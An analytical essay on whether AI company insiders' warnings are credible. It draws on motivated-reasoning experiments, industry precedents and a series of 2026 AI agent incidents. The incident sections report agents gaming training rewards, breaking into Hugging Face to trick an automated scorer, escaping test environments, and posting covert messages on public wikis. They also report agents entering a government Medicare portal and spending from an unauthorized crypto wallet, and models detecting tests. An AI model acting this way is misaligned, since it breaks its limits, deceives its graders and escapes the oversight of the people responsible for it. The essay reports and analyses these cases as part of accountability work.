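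Before these meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, and had a financial reason to answer honestly. People who expected to persuade someone estimated 62.0 per cent on average, and the others 57.8 per cent. The correct average was 50 per cent. The difference was no longer statistically significant without one unusually modest participant, but it was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, where the averages were 60.8 and 54.4 per cent.

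The researchers also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. They gave the persuaders feedback that was right only three times out of four, so some became more confident by luck. Evaluators then rated these people more highly, by about a third of a percentage point for each extra point of private confidence. Evaluators who had taken a short lesson in spotting lies showed no such effect. This fits poorly with Trivers's theory, which implies that sincere confidence should help most against listeners who are good at catching liars.

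People may also seek out good news. In another experiment, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) let participants gather information about their own performance. They found that participants searched in ways that made flattering answers more likely, and that the added confidence again made them more persuasive.

A founder raising money has similar incentives. Investors respond to confidence, so it helps the founder to believe that the company's agents will be powerful and that its staff can control them. The experiments give less reason to expect a founder to start believing that agents could cause a catastrophe, unless that belief also impresses investors.

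### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a listener who knows a speaker's bias corrects for it and is right on average. Real listeners often do not correct enough, and disclosing a conflict of interest can make the speaker's advice worse.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, which involved 147 students. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid for the estimator's accuracy, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. A note told some estimators about this conflict.

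| Advisers' incentive | Average advice |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest raised their average advice by $4. Estimators therefore needed to subtract $4 more than before to be no worse off, but they didn't subtract enough. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, while advisers earned more.

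The researchers suggest two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In follow-up research, participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. The evidence on deliberate exaggeration was mixed, because some advisers became more restrained after disclosure.

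Most of the exaggeration in the coin experiment was deliberate. Advisers also gave private estimates, which earned them money if accurate. Their public advice was $3.32 higher than these estimates without disclosure and more than $7 higher with it. Advisers with a conflict gave somewhat higher private estimates than other advisers did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how disclosure affects lying and exaggeration, but weak evidence about self-deception.

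Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In another experiment, participants chose between two dice with different prizes, and some advisers would benefit only if the participant chose the worse die. Among participants who received bad advice, 52 per cent followed it when they did not know of the adviser's interest, and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. After disclosure, participants trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it, since this might look like an accusation. They were less likely to follow bad advice if they could choose in private or had time to think.

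Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker object that listeners in those experiments could easily tell when an adviser had lied and could sometimes punish the adviser for it. Deck and Tracy conclude in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse even when advisers have reputations to protect, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

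The social pressure matters less for public statements about AI, because someone who reads Amodei's essay at home can reject it without embarrassment. But readers still have to decide how far to discount a claim for the speaker's stake. Everybody knows that Jensen Huang sells chips, but nobody can work out from that whether his estimate of zero should become one in a million or one in ten. Loewenstein and his colleagues found that people gave less weight to biased advice when they could compare it with unbiased advice, but only if both speakers' interests were clear, the bias was obvious and the listener received both pieces of advice at once.

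### Tobacco, oil, drugs, spaceflight and housing

The stakes in these experiments were small and usually lasted about an hour. Other industries show what can happen when people have much more to lose over many years, although what those people believed is often harder to tell.

Tobacco companies knew their products carried serious risks and concealed research on the harms for decades, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles about the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the other reviews. Some of the authors with industry ties may have been sincere, because a company can find and fund scientists who already doubt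 the danger without asking anyone to lie.

Exxon also knew about global warming. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that most of the warming projections Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate, and about as good as those of independent researchers. The scientists published some of this work in journals, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain climate science was. Exxon's scientists saw the risk despite the company's stake, but the stake shaped what the company told the public.

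Drug trials are harder to classify. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, which found that trials of drugs and medical devices were 34 per cent more likely to reach favorable conclusions if the manufacturer sponsored them. The sponsored trials did not look worse on standard measures of quality, so the difference probably came from other choices, such as which treatment to compare a drug with and which results to publish. Some companies have knowingly withheld bad results, but the review cannot show how many researchers knew their conclusions were too favorable.

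NASA's engineers saw a risk that its managers either missed or understated. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' lowest estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. It flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

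Feynman suggested that NASA's managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure funding, or may have sincerely believed in it because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. NASA was not trying to make a profit, so an organization can overstate safety even without shareholders.

In the American housing bubble, many insiders failed to see the risk. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) studied the home purchases of 400 midlevel managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities, investments that pay out as people repay their home loans. If they had known a crash was coming, the managers should have sold their homes or at least avoided buying more. On average they did neither between 2004 and 2006, and some bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones. They did no better with their own homes than lawyers or stock analysts who did not specialize in housing.

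The managers were risking their own money, but this did not improve their judgment. The study covers only midlevel staff, though, and someone can know that particular loans are bad without expecting a national crash.

### Who joins a company and who leaves

A company's staff can end up with unusual beliefs even if nobody adopts those beliefs after joining. People who think building advanced AI is justified are more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies, and people who stop thinking so are more likely to leave.

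Suppose a developer could hire from a pool of 1,000 researchers, half of whom think building advanced AI is justified. If 40 per cent of these supporters join but only 5 per cent of the doubters do, the company gets 200 supporters and 25 doubters. Supporters then make up about 89 per cent of its staff, compared with half of the pool. If 5 per cent of the supporters and 30 per cent of the doubters leave each year, and nobody replaces them, the supporters' share reaches 95 per cent after three years.

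Selection can also favor mistakes. Suppose the true risk of a project is 10 per cent, and five founders honestly estimate it at 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 per cent. Their average is correct. But if each founder will go ahead only if they estimate the risk at below 5 per cent, the only one who builds the project will be the one who underestimated the risk by a factor of five. No financial interest distorted that founder's judgement, so removing the conflict of interest would not correct it.

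Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar process in science, which they call industrial selection. A company funds researchers whose methods tend to produce results it likes, and doesn't otherwise interfere with their work. For example, companies that made drugs for irregular heartbeats supported scientists whose methods made the drugs look safe and effective. Those scientists could have been honest throughout, and many became leaders in their field. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

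Companies can also push critics out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired after she refused to retract a paper about problems with large language models.

Selection can produce staff who think AI is dangerous. Anthropic is well known for its warnings, so it is likely to attract people who take catastrophe seriously but think a careful company should build advanced AI anyway. People who see little danger might choose another developer, and people who think nobody should build such systems would probably not join any developer. Anthropic's staff might therefore be more pessimistic about AI than most researchers are, but more optimistic about Anthropic.

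Some doubters stay, either for the pay or because they hope to change the company from inside. Evan Hubinger, for example, supported Jacob Coxon's warning but kept his job at Anthropic. A survey could measure how strong selection is by comparing the views staff held before joining with those of people who turned down similar jobs. Without such evidence, a listener shouldn't treat the agreement of 1,000 employees as 1,000 independent judgements, since the company may have assembled people who already agreed.

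### Industry ties in AI research

University researchers may not be free of these biases either, because many academic papers also have links to the industry. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language AI from 2000 to 2024 and found that about 28 per cent had at least one author with a company affiliation. Only about 3 per cent came entirely from companies, so most of the industry's involvement was through joint work with academics. The links were more common at two of the field's leading conferences, whose organizer did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

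Bosten and Kleinberg did not test whether papers with industry authors reached different conclusions. The count also misses academics whose work a company has funded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than 1,000 people who had received Meta grants or fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledged the company as a funder. These figures compare people with papers, so they don't show how many authors failed to disclose funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did find individual cases of nondisclosure, and they think most of the researchers did not consider the money relevant.

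Meta's research on social media shows how an interest can affect results without fraud. One of its studies used a lenient statistical standard when looking for benefits to users' well-being. A later collaboration with academics used a stricter one when looking for effects on the 2020 US election. The collaboration found that people who left the platform were 2.6 per cent less likely to vote for Donald Trump. This result would have been statistically significant by the usual test, but it wasn't after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. The correction is good practice, but readers will get a flattering picture if researchers apply it to harms and not to benefits.

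A company can also avoid learning about a danger. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children who used Meta's virtual reality products. They also said Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta said any deletions would have protected children's privacy. If the allegations are true, later statements that Meta had no evidence of some harms could be sincere, because the company had chosen not to collect it.

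Most of these examples concern social media, not AI agents. The two industries have similar incentives, and some of the same companies work in both. But social media companies mainly study the behavior of their users, while AI developers can also test the models themselves. Outside researchers can repeat some of those tests once a model is public, which makes it harder for a developer to keep a false belief about how a released agent behaves.

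### How far the comparisons reach

In all five industries, the insiders who misled the public or themselves understated the danger. This history is therefore mainly a reason to doubt reassurances, such as Huang's estimate of zero or a developer's claim that its safeguards are good enough. It offers little support for the idea that money makes AI developers believe in catastrophe.

Motivated reasoning could still affect a warning. A developer would probably like to believe that its technology is extremely powerful, that somebody will build it anyway, that rivals are less careful, and that its own participation makes the world safer. Someone can believe all this and also think AI is very dangerous. The conclusion that the developer should keep building is then the most suspicious part of the argument.

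Amodei, for example, warned about swarms of agents but also argued against stopping development. He may be right about both. A reader who worries about motivated reasoning has more reason to scrutinize the arguments against stopping than the warning, because Anthropic has much more to lose if people reject those arguments.

The experiments do not show how large the bias is among AI executives. The prospect of earning €15 raised people's confidence by about 4 to 6 percentage points, which is far too little to explain the whole disagreement about catastrophe. But executives have billions of dollars at stake and have spent years arguing for their companies, and no experiment has reproduced those conditions.

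Beliefs about AI catastrophe are also harder to check against results. NASA's record of two losses in 135 flights eventually showed whose estimates were better, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. The next best check is to compare people who have similar information but different interests, as Feynman did with engineers and managers. Among the AI developers, technical staff and executives both issued warnings in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki and Evan Hubinger, who work closely with the models, were as worried in public as the people who run their companies. These developers' public statements therefore differ from the pattern at NASA, where managers were far more optimistic than engineers. But employees of AI companies often own shares too, and they may have joined because they already agreed with the founders.

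## What insiders can see, and what outside checks of their claims have found

Employees of AI companies may be biased, but they have seen far more of the newest agents than anyone else. Outsiders mostly know what the companies choose to publish. In 2026, a series of security incidents showed how much those publications leave out, and several outside reviews tested the companies' claims about their own models.

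### What only the companies have

Outside researchers cannot test a model that its developer keeps to itself. The main model behind the July attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack (OpenAI, 2026), so nobody outside the company can reproduce the model's behavior.

Developers also know how they trained a model. During training, a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards it for success, so a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, disclosed that the company had discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview in February because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April the company flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for faults, including rewards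 that could be gamed. An outsider could hardly have discovered either fact by testing the finished model.

The companies' third advantage is their collection of transcripts, which record an agent's actions and often its written reasoning. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in one investigation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

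Because companies hold these records, public lists of incidents depend on how open each company is. The research organization METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, collected 24 incidents from public sources for *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from documents Anthropic published about its own models, and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more incidents will look worse on such a list than one that keeps them secret. The counts therefore don't show how often each company's agents misbehave, or that companies missing from the list have had no incidents.

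Insiders may also have records they haven't read. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents used a secret message board throughout May and June 2026, and that staff did not notice for weeks. When staff discovered that agents had escaped their test environment, they cleaned up the affected system, but the agents escaped again two days later and no one noticed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

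Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first to reveal it, announcing on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers. It did not know whose model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains. OpenAI did not know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

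Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that an internal alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19. On July 20, a week after the attack, staff found evidence that their own agents were the attackers, and the company said so publicly on July 21.

In its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. It also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that the company had first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. Executives at other AI companies then demanded more details, according to Fortune (2026), while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. Insiders' extra knowledge is mostly about their own company, so a rival's chief executive may know little more about such an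 attack than the public does.

In a 37-page report published on August 26, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios made the same point in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents and was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published four weeks earlier.

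On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published a separate investigation at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for six days, interviewing nine of the company's researchers and receiving about 1,300 transcripts.

Their findings corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into marking the problems as properly solved. This motive is more worrying because it involves deceiving the system that checked their work. OpenAI had all the evidence in July but had not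 yet worked through it, so the mistake does not show that it was hiding anything.

The investigation also shows how far an outside check can depend on the company it examines:

- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, which excluded the agents' earlier misbehavior in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope.
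- OpenAI supplied the data. It first selected about 285 transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after they pointed out gaps and received more.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions without the report saying so.
- The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and expected that there were others they had missed.

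METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the work. It also had the conflict of interest that any outside evaluator has when it needs to be invited back. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

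### Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's one

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started the search on July 23, found three break-ins by the next day, notified the victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The agents were supposed to attack simulated targets in hacking exercises. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open, and they attacked real organizations.

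Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the attack. Without Anthropic's announcement, the public might never have heard of these cases, so the announcement is better evidence of openness than OpenAI's admission about an attack that the victim had already made public.

Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed involved these break-ins. An outside inspector who read 5,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about an 81 per cent chance of missing all six. Inspectors looking for rare events need either access to nearly all the records or a good way to search them.

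Anthropic's own search was also inadequate. The AI agent the company used to look through the transcripts missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic later explained that staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to give to METR. Preparing for the outside review therefore improved the company's knowledge before METR had read anything.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it had called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' aims. By the end of August it also described two alignment failures: the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* quotes Anthropic as saying that this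 behavior was more severe than any it had previously reported, though not a new kind of misalignment. The first interpretation was more flattering to Anthropic, but the company had published it after only a week of work and corrected it without waiting for METR's review.

Similar accidents can happen to testers who do not sell AI. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were grouping together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents, for example, had found a way out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody left open.

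Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident on August 6 and promised a full account once it had the facts, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) instead dates Meta's disclosure to August 5, the day Meta launched its first coding agent, when news of a break-in would have been especially unwelcome. Osmonbekov does not say when Meta learned of the incident, so it is unclear whether the company delayed the news.

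### What OpenAI reported late

The clearest case of a company choosing to stay silent involved a German-language programming wiki. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another there since mid-May and had made more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers documented the activity, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about it for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained its silence by saying the incident resembled others it had already shared. OpenAI added that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents.

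Independent investigators then traced the agents to about ten more websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits (Fortune, 2026). The investigators could find this activity because it had left traces on public pages, but they had no comparable way to look for break-ins to private systems.

On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of AI misbehavior and a new framework for disclosing it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. A month later, its public list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the four newest cases all dated from June and that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model bypassed a government website's access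 controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use.

Some of the delay therefore came from ignorance rather than secrecy. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, and the most recent case on the list happened on October 6, at most ten days before it became public. But OpenAI decides what goes on the list, and outsiders can't tell how many cases it has left off.

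The Australian government learned of an incident on its own systems almost three months after it happened. On June 18 an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs entered restricted parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI notified the responsible government agency on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly condemned the incident on September 24, and Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes him as calling it "fundamentally unacceptable".

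Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that the model reached patients' records. OpenAI said the model had seen summary statistics and the names of internal files. Albanese said the model had also written files to a government server. OpenAI did not mention this in its account, and investigators were still examining it. The government may be partly responsible for the delay in telling the Australian public, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

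| Incident | Who made it public | Time from the event to publication | What the first account lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | The victim | Days | Whose agents were responsible |
| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic | Up to about four months | The alignment failures that Anthropic named later |
| Anthropic's fourth | Anthropic | At least seven months | Anthropic's July search had missed it entirely |
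| Meta | The press, then Meta | Unclear | The victim's name and most of the details |
| German wiki | Researchers and Reuters | Over three months | OpenAI had published nothing about it |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI and the Australian government | About three months | Agreement on whether the model wrote files |

In several of these cases, a company said more only after someone else had spoken. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face did, Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's admission, and OpenAI discussed the wiki after researchers had exposed it. This fits the idea that companies with a financial stake are slow to publish bad news. But poor monitoring could also slow a company that had no such stake, and OpenAI's monitoring was plainly poor. The wiki is better evidence of a deliberate choice because OpenAI admitted that it had known and decided not to publish.

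The incidents also suggest that companies underestimated how badly their agents were behaving. Their early accounts mostly described less misconduct, or less troubling motives, than investigators later found. If the companies had been exaggerating the danger in July to attract attention, the later investigations would probably have found less than the companies had described.

### Checks on Claude Mythos Preview

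Claims about what a model can do are easier for outsiders to test, provided they have access to the model. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it cited a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws in software, a claim most people could not check.

OpenAI had imposed a similar restriction in February 2019, when it held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model in stages. When it published the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

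The best outside review of the Mythos claims is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 tests of hacking skill into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of the tests measured how well a model can exploit a known flaw, so the results support that part of Anthropic's claim.

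The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws is weaker. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million of free use of its models, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on running it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview then reported five more flaws, but only one was real, and it was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

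Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that its practical advantage over earlier models was unclear. The model did seem better at judging which flaws were serious, and it raised fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers time.

Some skeptics had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was a reasonable conclusion from the data they were using, because some published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger, which its staff knew but the skeptics did not.

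The AI Security Institute tested the model directly, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up over previous models in a field that was already improving rapidly. In one of the institute's simulated networks, the stronger version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed each time. But Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. This matters because Anthropic was warning about real software at large organizations, which often have people watching for intruders.

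These reviews make it hard to dismiss the announcement as hype. They support the claim about exploiting flaws but don't establish how much the model improved at finding them. The reviews are not fully independent of the companies, because Epoch AI took some of its scores from documents published by Anthropic and other developers.

### Claims that outsiders can and cannot check

Some insider claims have turned out to be wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found papers in which mathematicians had already solved them. The site had listed them as open because Bloom did not know about the papers. Weil deleted the post. Finding the papers was useful, but much less impressive than solving the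 problems would have been. Bloom could correct Weil quickly because the problems and the papers were public.

Some claims would be too dangerous to check in public. Suppose a developer announced that its unreleased model had found a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet. The developer would have good reason to keep the method secret, since criminals could use it before everyone had replaced the weak algorithm. But then independent cryptographers could not repeat the work or examine it the way Bloom did with the Erdős problems.

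The developer could instead show the method to a government cybersecurity agency, which could publish its verdict without revealing the method. This would work only if the agency had specialists who could judge the method. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies is partly meant to make such checks routine.

### Present systems and future ones

Insiders have some advantage in predicting the near future. Anthropic was training Mythos Preview in February, about two months before it announced the model. Its staff therefore had a chance to anticipate the jump in hacking ability, while outsiders who extended the public trend would have expected it about seven months later.

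Insiders did not predict how their agents would behave in the summer of 2026. OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face attack without monitoring that could catch such an attack in time. Anthropic told its agents that they were offline without checking that they were. Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov she was struck that developers had not anticipated the incidents better, given how long they had been testing agents' abilities.

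Even judgements about current models can rest on less evidence than outsiders might imagine. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports and received an unredacted version of one (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had based its judgement of its models' abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The models had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. The employees had used the models far more than outsiders had, but 16 colleagues at one company are likely to share some biases.

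Forecasts about future systems depend on things no company can look up in its records, such as how quickly training methods will improve, whether safeguards will keep pace, and what rivals and governments will do. Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months depends on several of these. Anthropic's transcripts can show that today's agents sometimes attack real systems, which is a reason to take the warning seriously. But the warning also depends on how capable next year's agents will be, and the events of 2026 give little reason to think insiders can predict this much better than well-informed outsiders.

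## Warnings made at personal cost or under legal liability

Nobody can check a forecast such as Amodei's until the period it covers has passed, but listeners can ask what a person stood to lose by making it. People who risk money or a job to say something usually mean it, although they can still be wrong. In September 2026 one researcher gave up shares in Anthropic to warn the public about AI, and colleagues who still worked there backed him. In October Anthropic put a warning of catastrophe into a document that investors can sue over.

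### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, four days before Amodei published his essay, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

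Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but carried on because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate under the pressure of a race, though he did not call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

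Coxon gave up shares by leaving Anthropic. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been there for four months, and employees must stay for six before they own any of the shares they were promised. If he had waited until early November, he would have owned some shortly before the stock began trading on November 19, the date given in Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Outsiders can't work out how much money he gave up without knowing how many shares he lost, but someone who wanted both to warn the public and to keep the money could have waited two months. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares by then.

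Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so a warning that frightened investors away from the whole industry would cost him money, while one that hurt only Anthropic might earn him some. But he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly, so his shares do not explain what he said. He may have wanted attention or a new career as a campaigner, and a post with more than 115 million views would help with either.

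Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", but four months at the company gave him only a limited basis for that prediction. He was better placed to report that models now detect when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

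Coxon also denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) partly supports him, since its journalists had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. If these accounts are right, some insiders have understated their fears in public, which is the opposite of what a marketing stunt would require. But readers cannot check the private conversations behind these accounts, and Axios conceded that the warnings themselves were vague and impossible to validate.

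### The colleagues who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". Gaydio, a British radio station, reported that he called the risk from present models low. He worried that AI would build smarter versions of itself, which he said was happening faster than expected. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how such systems might kill everyone.

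Some of Hubinger's claims deserve more trust than others. Few people are better placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, since his job is to work on one. His admission also reflected poorly on his own team and could hurt his employer, which was preparing to sell shares. The admission might help his team get more staff and computing power, but he could have asked for those in private. "Trying its best" is a compliment to the company that pays him, and the admission does not make it more credible. The 10 per cent figure is his personal judgement about systems that do not exist yet.

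Nolan compares this figure with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research project AI Impacts. The typical respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan considers the 10 per cent estimate close to Hubinger's, but Hubinger was considerably more pessimistic, because he meant the next ten years and the survey set no deadline. Models also improved a great deal between 2022 and 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

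Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. Senior employees usually own more shares, so if he is right, a large stake does not reliably make people complacent. The difference could also arise because the founders, who had left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety, promoted people who shared their fears. Marks gave no figures, but a confidential staff survey could test his claim.

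Both men took some risk by criticizing their employer's progress during preparations for a share sale. The risk may have been small, since Hubinger kept his job and a company known for discussing catastrophe would look hypocritical if it fired someone for doing the same. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signing a letter with so many others is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly each person feels, but better evidence that the concern is common.

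### Silence and OpenAI's exit agreements

Some researchers who leave with a public letter are not warning about AI agents. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left on February 9, 2026. *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* reports that his letter described a world in peril from interconnected crises and that he planned to study poetry. The letter showed that a senior safety researcher was troubled, but it gave little information about what any model had done. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, mainly in protest against advertising in ChatGPT. Counting Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon as three warnings of catastrophe would exaggerate the evidence.

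Researchers who leave without saying anything are even harder to interpret, because they may have promised to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to agree never to criticize the company or mention the agreement. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake they had already earned in the company.

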